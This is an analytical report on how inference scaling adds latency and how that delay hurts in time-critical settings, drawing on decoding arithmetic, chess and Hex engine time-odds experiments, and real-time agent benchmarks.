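# Latency costs of inference scaling in time-critical contests

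## Why more computation at inference takes more time

Inference is running a trained artificial-intelligence model to produce output, and inference scaling is using more computation at that stage to get a better result. A language model can use the extra computation to write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or to attempt the same problem many times so that a person or a program can pick the best attempt. Both methods use chips and electricity. A longer chain also increases latency, the time from receiving an observation to committing to an action. A few more minutes hardly matter to a student with a mathematics problem, but they matter a good deal when an opponent can act in the meantime, as in a chess game with clocks, a securities market, a break-in on a computer network or a military confrontation.

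One model is stronger than another here if it achieves more with the same inference compute. In a time-critical contest, a side with the weaker model but plenty of chips can try to close the gap by letting its model reason longer or make more attempts. It is then substituting inference compute for model quality, which takes more time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimated in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. He did not estimate how much time the extra inference takes. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ord's rule of thumb adds the two kinds of compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), counting each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 of one in pre-training. A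 model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute might then perform like a model trained with 10^27. One of the two studies behind the estimate concerned board games, and Ord warns against relying on the formula because the benefit varies with the task. The benefit is largest where solutions can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and where people also need a long time. Many techniques also reach a plateau where more compute stops helping, though that point has been moving. OpenAI's o3 model made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

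The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, published a revised version as a technical report, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Since the two texts share an author and most of their argument, they count as one source. Both argue that inference scaling shifts advantage towards whoever can pay for compute at the moment of use, so richer users get better answers. A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, must still pay to run it, which makes the theft worth less to anyone who wants to use the model widely. The GovAI report adds an exception. An actor who wants very high performance on a small number of tasks can concentrate compute on those alone, which makes more models good enough for the purpose. In a contest, this exception applies to a side with a weaker model and only a few decisions to make.

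Both versions mention latency only in a single footnote, without analysing it, in a passage about how many copies of a model a developer can run at once. If inference per task grows a hundredfold, the same chips can serve only one per cent as many tasks. Ord writes that one might instead think of this as "slowing these systems down by that factor". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had estimated that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but systems that reach a given level of intelligence through inference scaling could end up slower than people. Ord calls the two descriptions "somewhat" equivalent because both give the same amount of work per day. That holds for total labour but is badly wrong for a single decision against an opponent, which arrives on time if fewer copies run and takes a hundred times longer if each system slows down. A forum post, *Implications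 of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, also draws a conclusion about speed from cost. If the first human-level systems cost as much to run as o3 in its most expensive setting, about $3,000 a task, its author worries less about "speed" superintelligence in that first generation. This argument is also about price and leaves open how long any one answer takes.

### One token at a time

The delay arises because a language model writes one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. It can process all the prompt's tokens simultaneously, but it must finish each output token before starting the next. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes how the model passes the previous step's token through all its layers, taking account of everything written so far, and produces a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, which becomes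 the input to the next pass. A response of T tokens therefore typically takes T sequential passes, and *Optimus* (2026) states that latency grows linearly with output length. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) calls the writing phase "inherently sequential".

Each pass is slow mostly because the chip has to fetch data. To produce one token, it must move the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units and use each weight once, then repeat the process for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, on Nvidia's A100 chip, whose memory delivers 2 terabytes a second. Reading the weights takes 70 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, would take less than half a millisecond, since the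 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and the model generates a single stream of text at about 14 tokens a second.

A second stream costs almost nothing in time, because once a weight has arrived the chip can apply it to many texts at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time per token on a single device as the larger of two quantities:

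time per token = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of streams in the batch, and C the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs per second. The first quantity, the reading time, does not depend on b, so adding streams leaves the time per token unchanged until the second quantity is as large. This happens at b = p·C / 2B, which is 156 streams for the A100 with 16-bit weights. The chip's throughput, its total output across all streams, can therefore rise 156-fold while each stream's decoding speed stays at 14 tokens per second.

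This idealised sum omits the key-value cache, the model's record of its own earlier tokens, which the chip must also reread at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the cache of a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model (one of Meta's open models) at 42.9 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, against 140 gigabytes of weights. At that length, each new token requires about 30 per cent more reading than the first did, so a long chain of reasoning slows down as it grows. Because each stream has its own cache, batching cannot share these reads between streams.

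A side with plenty of chips can divide the model's weights among them so that each chip reads only a fraction, but the chips must then exchange partial results several times in every layer. In the simplest version of Erdil's formula, reading time falls in proportion to the number of chips, while the time for these exchanges grows with its square root. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100 chips, the formula gives a top speed of 234 tokens a second with 26 chips, roughly ten times the speed it gives for one chip. Adding another hundred chips to that one stream would make it slower, because at this scale the delay between chips matters more than memory bandwidth.

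Some methods avoid the limit of one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding with an acceptance rate of 80 per cent raises the speed from 69 to 95 tokens a second for the 70-billion-weight Llama, and from 35 to 71 for a 405-billion-weight model. Diffusion models avoid writing in sequence by producing a whole output at once and then refining it over several rounds, but the language models in general use still write in order.

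### Longer chains and more attempts

Sequential scaling produces one longer chain of reasoning, in which each token depends on those before it. Many vendors let users control it through a reasoning-effort setting. Parallel scaling runs many attempts at once, and a person or program then chooses one answer or combines several. The two can use similar amounts of computation, since 100 attempts of 2,000 tokens and one chain of 200,000 tokens both total 200,000 tokens. But if each attempt or chain runs at 80 tokens a second, the attempts all finish in 25 seconds, while the chain takes nearly 42 minutes.

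Ord's two descriptions of the same drawback apply to different uses of the additional compute. If it goes into parallel attempts, the owner can serve fewer tasks, and each takes about as long as before, plus the time to choose among the attempts. If it goes into longer chains, each task takes longer. A weaker side with many chips would prefer parallel attempts, but how far it can rely on them depends on how much they improve results and whether anyone can recognise the right answer among them. When a problem's steps build on one another, parallel attempts cannot use each other's findings, so the weaker side needs longer chains, which take more time.

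### Adding up the delay

A system that acts in the world usually goes through several steps, reading the situation, reasoning, perhaps running a program or a search, and reading the result. Its latency is the sum over those steps:

latency = Σ ( waiting time + time to read the prompt + tokens generated / decoding speed + time spent on tools )

If a step uses 20,000 tokens of reasoning at 80 tokens a second, the third term alone is 250 seconds, or a little over four minutes. Eighty is a fair speed for illustration because Erdil calculated that efficient commercial set-ups for five well-known models on H100 chips would run at between 61 and 128 tokens a second.

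The first two terms are small by comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how long models took to return the first piece of text after a request, with reasoning switched off. This time includes network delay, routing, queueing and reading the prompt. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, Epoch's fitted curves give about 1.8 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.6 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reading causes a long delay only when the prompt is very long. GPT-6 Sol, for example, took about 17 seconds at 850,000 tokens.

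When a task has many short steps, writing takes a smaller share of the total time. If the same 20,000 tokens are spread over 40 steps of 500 tokens, and each step also needs 2 seconds of waiting and reading and 5 seconds for a tool to run, the task lasts 530 seconds. Writing still takes 250 of those seconds, while waiting and reading take 80 and tools take 200. Doubling the decoding speed now saves 125 seconds, which makes the system only about 1.3 times as fast, because a better chip doesn't shorten the time spent on tools.

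Ma and Patterson distinguish two measures that vendors report, the time to the first token and the time to completion. Reasoning models lengthen both because they write many "thought" tokens before the first one the user sees. In a contest, a better measure than either is the time until the system commits an action, including any time it first spends finishing a sentence, calling a tool and checking the outcome.

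### Deadlines, races and stale information

Whether 250 seconds is a long time depends on how delay causes harm. Under a deadline, an action is worthless after a fixed moment, but finishing early earns nothing. A student in an examination can therefore use every minute until the invigilator collects the papers. In a race, the first side to act takes most or all of the prize. If two people want the same second-hand bicycle and one spends the evening comparing prices, the other buys it first. Information goes stale, even without a competitor, when the situation changes while the system is still reasoning about an earlier state. A driver who works out the best route while the car keeps moving may find it just after passing the exit.

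The value of extra thinking time depends on the type of latency cost. Let q(t) be the quality of a decision after t seconds. With a deadline at T, the action is worth q(t) up to T and zero afterward, so the system should think until just before T, and being slower hurts only if the system cannot finish something useful by then. In a race, the expected value is q(t) multiplied by the probability that the rival has not yet acted. When information goes stale, the value is q(t) multiplied by a factor that shrinks as conditions change. In both the race and the stale-information case, the system should stop when the proportional gain in quality from another second of thought has fallen to the proportional loss in that probability or factor.

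Inference scaling does poorly under that rule because, by Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in computation brings roughly the same gain. Going from 10 seconds to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each extra second therefore adds less, while the loss from waiting another second may not shrink. If a piece of information loses one per cent of its remaining value each second, 78 per cent is left after 25 seconds and 8 per cent after 250. A decision made after 250 seconds would have to be nearly ten times as good as one made after 25 to justify the longer wait.

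### Whether the stronger model is also the faster one

The stronger of two systems is often the slower one, because stronger models have tended to be larger, and a larger model has more weights to read for every token. Erdil derives that for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the shortest achievable time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit this rule closely. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights needed 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, so the largest wrote at about an eighth of the speed of the smallest.

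The pattern also appears when models read prompts. In Epoch AI's timings with a prompt of 100,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5 took about 3.8 seconds to produce its first token, while the smaller Sonnet 5 took 1.8. GPT-6 Astra took 3.6 seconds, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took 1.9. The Opus measurements were noisy, and some of the difference may come from time spent in queues rather than from the models. Newer versions within one line do not get steadily slower or faster. GPT-6.1 Sol took a second longer than GPT-6 Sol on short prompts and two seconds less on very long ones.

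A model's design can also weaken the link between its size and its speed. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of them), so generating a single stream requires reading only part of the weights. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 has a top speed of 215 tokens a second, compared with 122 for the dense Llama model with 405 billion weights. A stronger side with better engineers may therefore have the faster model, but this depends on the engineering and has to be established case by case.

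The stronger model's more dependable advantage in time, if it has one, is that it may need fewer tokens. Generation time is the number of tokens divided by decoding speed. A model that generates 40 tokens a second and needs 5,000 to solve a problem finishes in 125 seconds, while one that generates 80 a second and needs 20,000 takes 250. The model with the slower decoding speed finishes first here, but if it needed 12,000 tokens, it would take 300 seconds and finish second.

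Ord's and Erdil's rules together give a rough estimate of the time penalty for using a weaker model. By Ord's figure of 0.7, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 27 times its usual inference compute to catch up. When a developer cuts training compute tenfold in the standard way, the model has about a third as many weights, as the appendix to the GovAI report explains, and by the square-root rule it writes each token about 1.8 times as fast. If all the additional compute goes into one longer chain, and both models would normally use the same number of tokens, the weaker one takes about 15 times as long. Across Ord's full range, in which ten times the inference is worth three to ten times the pre-training, the weaker model takes from about 6 times to more than 50 times as long. These estimates rest on rules of thumb for dense models and assume that the weaker model doesn't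 plateau. A comparable quantity has been measured for chess engines, called time odds, which is the ratio of thinking times at which a weaker and a stronger player do equally well.

A single ratio also hides the effect of task size. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives two reasons why models now use more compute than they used to. They take on larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, and they use more compute on a given task relative to what a human would cost. Redwood calls only the second inference scaling. According to Redwood, a task twice as long at first takes a model about twice the compute, much as it would take a person about twice the time. Past some length the returns diminish, and Redwood suggests that in fields where answers are easy to check, a model might then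 need eight times the compute to handle tasks twice as long. A more capable model stays in the proportional range up to longer task lengths.

Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at the same relative cost, whereas Ord attributes performance gains to ever more inference. The charts in Redwood's post use invented data, so this is a conjecture about the shape of the curves. A reader of the post suggested checking whether the inference cost of tasks doubles faster than their length does.

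Whichever of them is right about 2025, the distinction is useful for contests because it shows where the time penalty arises. Taking an hour over a job that would occupy a person for a week does not show that a system is slow, and two systems can only be compared on the same task. On a task short enough to lie within the proportional range of both models, the weaker one may need hardly more computation than the stronger, and if it is smaller it may well finish first. On a task four times longer than the weaker model's range, Redwood's illustrative figure implies that the weaker model would need 64 times the compute it needs at the limit of that range, while a model still within its own range would need only four times as much. If the weaker model has to spend that compute in a single chain, and both models decode at the same speed, it takes sixteen times as long to answer.

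## How much extra thinking time a weaker chess engine needs

Chess engines are programs that search through possible continuations before choosing a move, and they make it easy to measure the effect of unequal thinking time. An experimenter can set each engine's thinking time, have two engines play thousands of games and count the results. An engine plays better with more time, and newer versions usually beat older ones at equal time, so the results show how much extra time an older version needs to match a newer one.

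### Ratings and the derivation of time odds

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which predict a result from the difference d between two players' ratings:

expected score of the higher-rated player = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An engine rated 50 Elo points above its opponent is expected to score 57 per cent, and one rated 200 points above is expected to score 76 per cent, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they depend on the conditions of play. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, ratings computed with different pools of opponents are hard to compare, and a precise figure typically takes tens of thousands of games.

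A simple model says that each doubling of thinking time adds the same number of points:

S(t) = a + b·log2(t)

S(t) is the engine's strength with t seconds of thought, a is the program's quality (its rating with one second) and b is its gain per doubling. Suppose a stronger engine with quality a_s thinks for t_s seconds, a weaker one with quality a_w thinks for t_w, and both have the same b. They play equally well when

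a_s + b·log2(t_s) = a_w + b·log2(t_w)

Collecting the times on one side gives log2(t_w / t_s) = (a_s − a_w) / b, and therefore

time odds = t_w / t_s = 2^(gap / b)

where the gap is the difference in rating at equal time. As an illustrative example, take a gap of 200 points and a gain of 50 points per doubling. The weaker engine needs four doublings, or 16 times the thinking time, so it takes 48 seconds to match a move that the stronger engine finds in 3. Since b sits in the exponent, the answer is sensitive to it. With a gain of 40 points per doubling the time odds are 32, and with 25 they are 256.

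If two engines gain different amounts of strength from each doubling of thinking time, the ratio of thinking times that makes them equal changes with the time available. If the stronger engine gains more per doubling, its lead grows as both get more time, and the weaker engine needs a larger multiple of its opponent's time to match it.

### What a doubling is worth to current engines

The Stockfish project publishes its own measurements on a page called *Useful data*. In one set of matches, Stockfish 17 (released September 2024) played Stockfish 14 (July 2021). Stockfish 17 had either 10 or 60 seconds for the whole game, plus a small increment per move, and Stockfish 14 had up to eight times as much. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead in Elo points.

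| Time given to Stockfish 14 | Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds | Stockfish 17 has 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times | −18 | 46 |

At equal time the gap was nearly the same in both columns, but extra time helped Stockfish 14 much less in the longer games. From the first row to the last, it gained about 61 points per doubling of its time when it started from 10 seconds and about 39 when it started from 60. With these values the formula gives time odds of about 6.6 and 18. The project's own estimates, which use a rating adjusted for the choice of openings, are 6 and 16. The 16 is extrapolated, because the published results stop at eightfold time, where Stockfish 17 was still ahead.

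An engine three years older needed 6 times as much thinking time to match the newer one in very fast games, and probably more than 12 times as much in slower games. Even the slower games are extremely fast by human standards, and no one has published the same test for games lasting hours.

Other measurements also show the gain shrinking. In a test of Komodo discussed in the TalkChess thread *Doubling of time control*, the first doubling of thinking time added 144 points and the second added 133. In an older match on the Stockfish page, one copy of the engine had 60 seconds and the other had eight times as long. The extra time added 218 points, an average of 73 per doubling. Newer versions seem to gain less. In five-second games, 20 per cent more time added 38 points for Stockfish 7 and 25 for Stockfish 15.

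Part of this decline comes from draws. Two very strong engines draw most games that begin from a balanced position, and a draw doesn't show which engine played better moves. The matches in the table therefore used openings that favour one side, and the engines played each opening twice, swapping colours. When the testers used more balanced openings in the 60-second games, 62 per cent of these pairs ended level at equal time, up from 15 per cent with the original openings. Stockfish 17's lead fell from 164 Elo points to 72, and Stockfish 14's gain per doubling of time fell from 39 points to about 21. Because both numbers shrank, the formula still gives time odds of about 10. Time odds depend less on the openings than Elo points do, so they better measure how far extra time can make up for a weaker engine.

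A contributor to the same TalkChess discussion attributed the decline to a flaw in the Elo model. He argued that an engine finds much better moves in an hour than in a second, and that the additional draws probably show more careful play by both sides. Another contributor fitted the Komodo results with a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. The two views are compatible because moves can keep improving after the improvement stops changing results, but in a contest the weaker side benefits only if the results change.

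A weaker engine can need higher time odds at longer time controls even though the rating gap is smaller. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish versions at short, long and very long time controls. Stockfish 18 (January 2026) leads Stockfish 11 (January 2020) by 395 points at the short control, 244 at the long one and 225 at the very long one. The time odds still rise if the rating gain from each doubling of thinking time shrinks faster than the gap, as it did between the two columns of the table.

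### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The best-known time-odds matches were between Stockfish and AlphaZero, two engines with very different designs. Stockfish at that time scored positions with a formula that experts had written and tuned by hand. It examined a vast number of positions using alpha-beta search, which discards a line of play once it is provably worse than another. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network estimates the result of the game and assigns a probability to each move. AlphaZero then uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate a series of continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. The outcome of each simulation guides the next, and the program plays a move that the simulations visited often.

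In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million. Both had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest, scoring 57 per cent, which is equivalent to a lead of only about 52 Elo points.

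The researchers then cut AlphaZero's time but not Stockfish's. With a tenth of Stockfish's time, AlphaZero searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions and still won the match. According to the Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), Stockfish began to outscore it only at odds of 30 to 1. The engines would therefore have been even at time odds between 10 to 1 and 30 to 1, even though the rating gap was small. AlphaZero must have lost only about 11 to 16 rating points for each halving of its time, far less than Stockfish 14 gained per doubling in its 60-second games.

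Draws again explain much of this. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which draws are rarer, AlphaZero won 91 per cent of its games against the champion program Elmo at equal time and 46 per cent with a hundredth of the time. If draws are left out, AlphaZero lost about 65 rating points each time its thinking time was halved. The rating gap at equal time was roughly 400 points in shogi and 52 in chess, but the extra time the weaker engine needed to match AlphaZero differed much less. It needed a little under 100 times as much in shogi and 10 to 30 times as much in chess.

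These matches measured how much time the stronger engine could give up, not how much the weaker one would have to add. Stockfish might have needed more than 30 times its three hours to catch up. In an earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) plotted strength against thinking time, from 40 milliseconds a move upwards, and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did. The ratio also compares clock time on different hardware, not computation. Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores and could not use the four specialised chips that AlphaZero had in addition, so the odds describe two complete systems.

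AlphaZero mainly played Stockfish 8, the 2016 champion, though it also beat a version from January 2018. Stockfish has used a neural network since version 12, and in the project's five-second games Stockfish 15 was rated about 530 points above Stockfish 8. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's engines. Still, AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions per second as its opponent and needed less time, because it was better at choosing which positions to examine.

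### Training against search in Hex

More thinking time can also make up for less training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because its rules are simple and its board can be any size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played each other in matches of 1,024 games. The best snapshots also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to give the ratings a fixed reference point.

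In the range where training still helped, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. All these players built a search tree of 64 positions before each move. Jones then varied the tree from 1 to 512 positions without further training, so any change in strength came from thinking during play.

On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a fifteenfold cut in compute during play. This held down to a search tree of a single position, where the player relies on its network alone. Together, the two findings imply a gain of about 130 points for each doubling of search, more than twice what Stockfish 14 gained in its ten-second games.

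Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the network might meet. A side with few decisions to make needs the fifteenfold increase in computation only a few times, but it has to do that computation while the clock is running.

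Fifteen times the computation takes fifteen times as long only if the network and the chip stay the same and the search runs one simulation at a time. A less-trained player may have a smaller network, which evaluates each position faster. Neumann and Gros (2022) raise this point in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, a study of the board games Connect Four and Pentago. They calculated that AlphaZero might have become stronger with the same training compute if its network had been up to a hundred times larger, provided that the scaling law they found also holds for chess, shogi and Go. They add that a smaller network may still be preferable when each move has a time limit.

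The closest later figure for language models is Ord's rule of thumb for exchanging inference and pre-training compute. Jones's rate, when inverted, makes ten times the search worth about seven times the training, which falls within Ord's range of three to ten. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Ord's estimate rests partly on board games. For most questions, a language model has no equivalent of the exact rules that let a Hex program follow each line of play to a certain win or loss.

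### Ceilings, and a board that waits

The log-time model assumes that every doubling of thinking time brings the same gain. But Jones found that the strength of each Hex snapshot followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so a poorly trained player levelled off below perfect play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible curve to the results for one of his networks, and it accurately predicted the strength at search sizes left out of the fit. The flattening may therefore be predictable from smaller searches.

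The weaker engine needs much more time if its gains from thinking longer have a ceiling. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that its first doubling of thinking time adds 50 points and each further doubling adds 80 per cent as much as the one before. The gains are 50, 40, 32 and so on, and they never total more than 250, so no amount of time would close a gap of 300 points. To close the earlier gap of 200 points, the weaker engine needs about 148 times the thinking time instead of 16 times, which means more than seven minutes to match a move that the stronger engine finds in 3 seconds.

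The point at which extra search stops helping also varies within a single game. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns depend on the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function. A single value of b therefore averages over easy and hard decisions, and a system that could distinguish them would save its time for the hard ones.

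Chess also penalizes slow thinking unusually lightly, because the position stays the same until the player moves. Delay only uses up time on the clock, which is a penalty of the deadline type, whereas in experiments where the situation changes while the player thinks, a good answer can arrive too late to be useful. A tournament with equal clocks would not give the weaker engine 48 seconds for every 3 the stronger one gets, so it would need a computer 16 times as fast to compensate. The Komodo test was also run without "pondering", in which an engine keeps calculating during its opponent's turn. With pondering allowed, the stronger engine could use those 48 seconds too, and whenever it guessed the coming move correctly, it would start its turn with most of its calculation done.

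## Language models in games and web tasks that do not pause

Unlike a chess position, many situations keep changing while a system thinks. A language model that takes eight seconds to choose a cinema seat may click on one that somebody else has just booked. Most tests of AI agents (models that act through software, such as by clicking and typing) pause the task until the model answers, so they don't measure the effect of this delay. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built tests in which the task keeps running while the model thinks. Some of these can also run the same task with pauses, and the difference between the two scores measures how much the delay lowers performance.

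### One task on three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 50 tasks that do not pause, 20 of them games and 30 on imitation websites. In one task the model has to win a live auction without paying more than $3,600, and in another it steers a moving snake to five apples. The model can receive a new screenshot every second, with labels on the things it can click. It replies with a single action, which may be to wait.

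The tasks can run on three clocks. On the wall clock, a task advances by however long the answer really takes, including time in the network and the vendor's queue. On the paused clock, it stands still until the answer arrives. The token clock ignores real time and charges for the length of the answer:

delay = n / (B·f)

Here n is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts, including its hidden reasoning, f is the number of screenshots per second, and B is the number of tokens that fit between two screenshots. In the main experiments f was 1 and B was 64, so an answer of 320 tokens took effect five seconds after the screenshot that prompted it, and the model missed the screenshots in between. Because the delay is calculated from the number of tokens, it does not depend on the speed of the vendor's servers.

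At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of the tasks on the paused clock and 14 per cent on the wall clock. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70 and 24 per cent. On the token clock, Claude completed 30 per cent and Gemini 34 per cent. The wall-clock figures match the first of three runs, and the averages over all three were similar, at 13 per cent for Claude and 25 per cent for Gemini.

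Extra reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the task paused, and usually hurt when the task kept running. With more effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42 to 58 per cent on the paused clock but fell from 16 to 8 per cent on the wall clock, or from 18 to 11 per cent averaged over the three runs. Of the nine models run at both effort settings on the wall clock, six averaged fewer successes at high effort and the other three gained at most 1.3 percentage points. Results on the token clock were mixed. With more effort, Opus 5 fell from 44 to 30 per cent, while Kimi K3 rose from 24 to 36 per cent.

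Longer reasoning raised the weaker model's score when the clock was paused but lowered it when the clock kept running. On the paused clock at low effort, Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 62 per cent to 42, and raising Sol's effort cut that gap to 4 points. On the wall clock at low effort, Sol led by 18 per cent to 15, but raising its effort dropped it to 11, behind Opus 5. The wall-clock margins are narrow for 150 attempts per setting, so the reversal is only suggestive.

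Tang and colleagues also varied B to see how success depends on the task's pace. The table gives success rates in per cent at low effort, with the three-run average on the wall clock for comparison.

| Model | 32 tokens a second | 64 tokens a second | 128 tokens a second | Paused | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 44 | 56 | 62 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 27 |
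| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34 | 32 | 42 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 24 | 58 | 60 | 13 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 8 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4 | 2 | 18 | 22 | 13 |

Every column except the last appears to rest on a single run of 50 tasks, so differences of less than about ten points may be chance. The first four models did worse on the wall clock than with a token clock of only 32 tokens a second, which is slower than commercial services usually generate text. So much of their real delay probably came from sending screenshots, queueing and reading the history rather than from generating text. The last two are streaming models, which keep a session open and take in new input continuously. They did better on the wall clock than at 32 tokens a second, and Tang and colleagues suggest that efficient serving partly explains why they were competitive there.

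Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small visual games for *Gym-Anything-RT*. In one, the player types a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 per cent of the games at natural speed, 57 per cent when they ran 64 times slower, and 75 per cent when they froze before each action. The 64-fold slowdown, which is like time odds in the chess experiments, therefore did not fully make up for Astra's delay. More effort raised its score from 58 to 66 per cent on versions of the tasks that did not require real-time action, but only from 8 to 9 per cent on the real-time versions.

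### Fast models that choose badly

Despite the damage done by delay, a slower model outperformed the quickest one in *Realtime-Bench*. GPT-6 Astra at high effort took about four seconds of wall-clock time per decision, completed 43 per cent of the tasks on average, and completed 36 per cent of them in all three runs. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options without writing text, took less than half a second per decision and completed only 8 per cent of the tasks in all three runs.

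That comparison understates Jev's performance on web tasks. Jev cannot read screenshots, so the researchers gave it a text description of each page and ran it only on the 30 web tasks. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the total is 50, which suggests that the 20 games count as failures. On the web tasks alone, Jev would average about 20 per cent, against 52 per cent for Astra, even though Astra takes more than eight times as long per decision.

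*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order between Jev and a slower reasoning model. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has nearly the same name as the other one and scores progress from 0 to 100 in six arcade games, including Mario and Tetris. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six games when they paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.5 and Jev averaged 13.5. GPT-6.1 Sol took 19 seconds per answer, so it had hardly any control in a game like Snake, where the snake moves every two-thirds of a second. Astra's four seconds were short enough for many of the web tasks in the other benchmark.

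Once a model is quick enough for the game, further speed helps less than better choices. Pan and colleagues found that among models that all answer within a second, the larger and slower ones often did better. The 27-billion-weight version of a decision model called Clef took 0.65 seconds and scored 16.3, while a 9-billion-weight version took 0.31 seconds and scored 7.7.

How quick is quick enough depends on how often the right choice changes. *StreamDecisionBench* puts this in a simple rule. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) considers a system that is always right about what it last saw but takes L seconds to respond. At every change in the correct decision, the old one stays in force for about L seconds too long. If the correct decision changes r times a second, the share of time for which the system is right is roughly

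share of time correct = 1 − r·L

as long as L is shorter than the gap between changes. With a change every 20 seconds, a perfect system that takes 4 seconds is right 80 per cent of the time, and one that takes 19 seconds is right 5 per cent of the time. A hasty system with no delay at all would do better than the slower of these if it chose correctly in one case out of ten. Switching off reasoning shortens L but may spoil the choices. In the benchmark's own tests, a model called Terra without reasoning was right 55.5 per cent of the time, close to Jev's 58.5, while another called Luna fell to 30.9.

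*Realtime-Bench* compared agents with 27 participants recruited online, five of whom tried each task with a mouse and keyboard. In the games, people succeeded 72 per cent of the time, while no agent exceeded 32 per cent. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7 per cent of the time and Astra 52 per cent. The participants acted every 0.87 seconds on average in the games, compared with every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for the agents. On the web tasks, they had to learn unfamiliar rules. They could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, but acting quickly did not help them much. An agent can therefore outperform people despite a delay of several seconds when the difficulty lies in working out what to do.

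Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review the recordings and assign one main cause to each of 2,326 failures on the wall clock. In 19 per cent of them the agent had reasoned for too long, in 13 per cent it had acted when it should have waited or the reverse, and in 9 per cent it had lost track of a change on the screen. Another 21 per cent were unfinished tasks, and 16 per cent were clumsy handling of the interface. Some tasks were unfinished because slow servers held the agent up, so delay may account for more than 19 per cent of failures. The labels are rough because one model assigned them all, and some of the recordings were its own.

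Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned for too long in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game with ten seconds for each move. It noted the limit in its reasoning, then kept rechecking the coordinates of its move for 1,501 tokens and answered after 12.5 seconds. Either a faster chip or stopping 400 tokens earlier would have let it answer in time. Models with a fixed level of effort, such as Jev, almost never failed by reasoning for too long. Misjudging whether to act caused 26 per cent of their failures, compared with 10 per cent for models at high effort.

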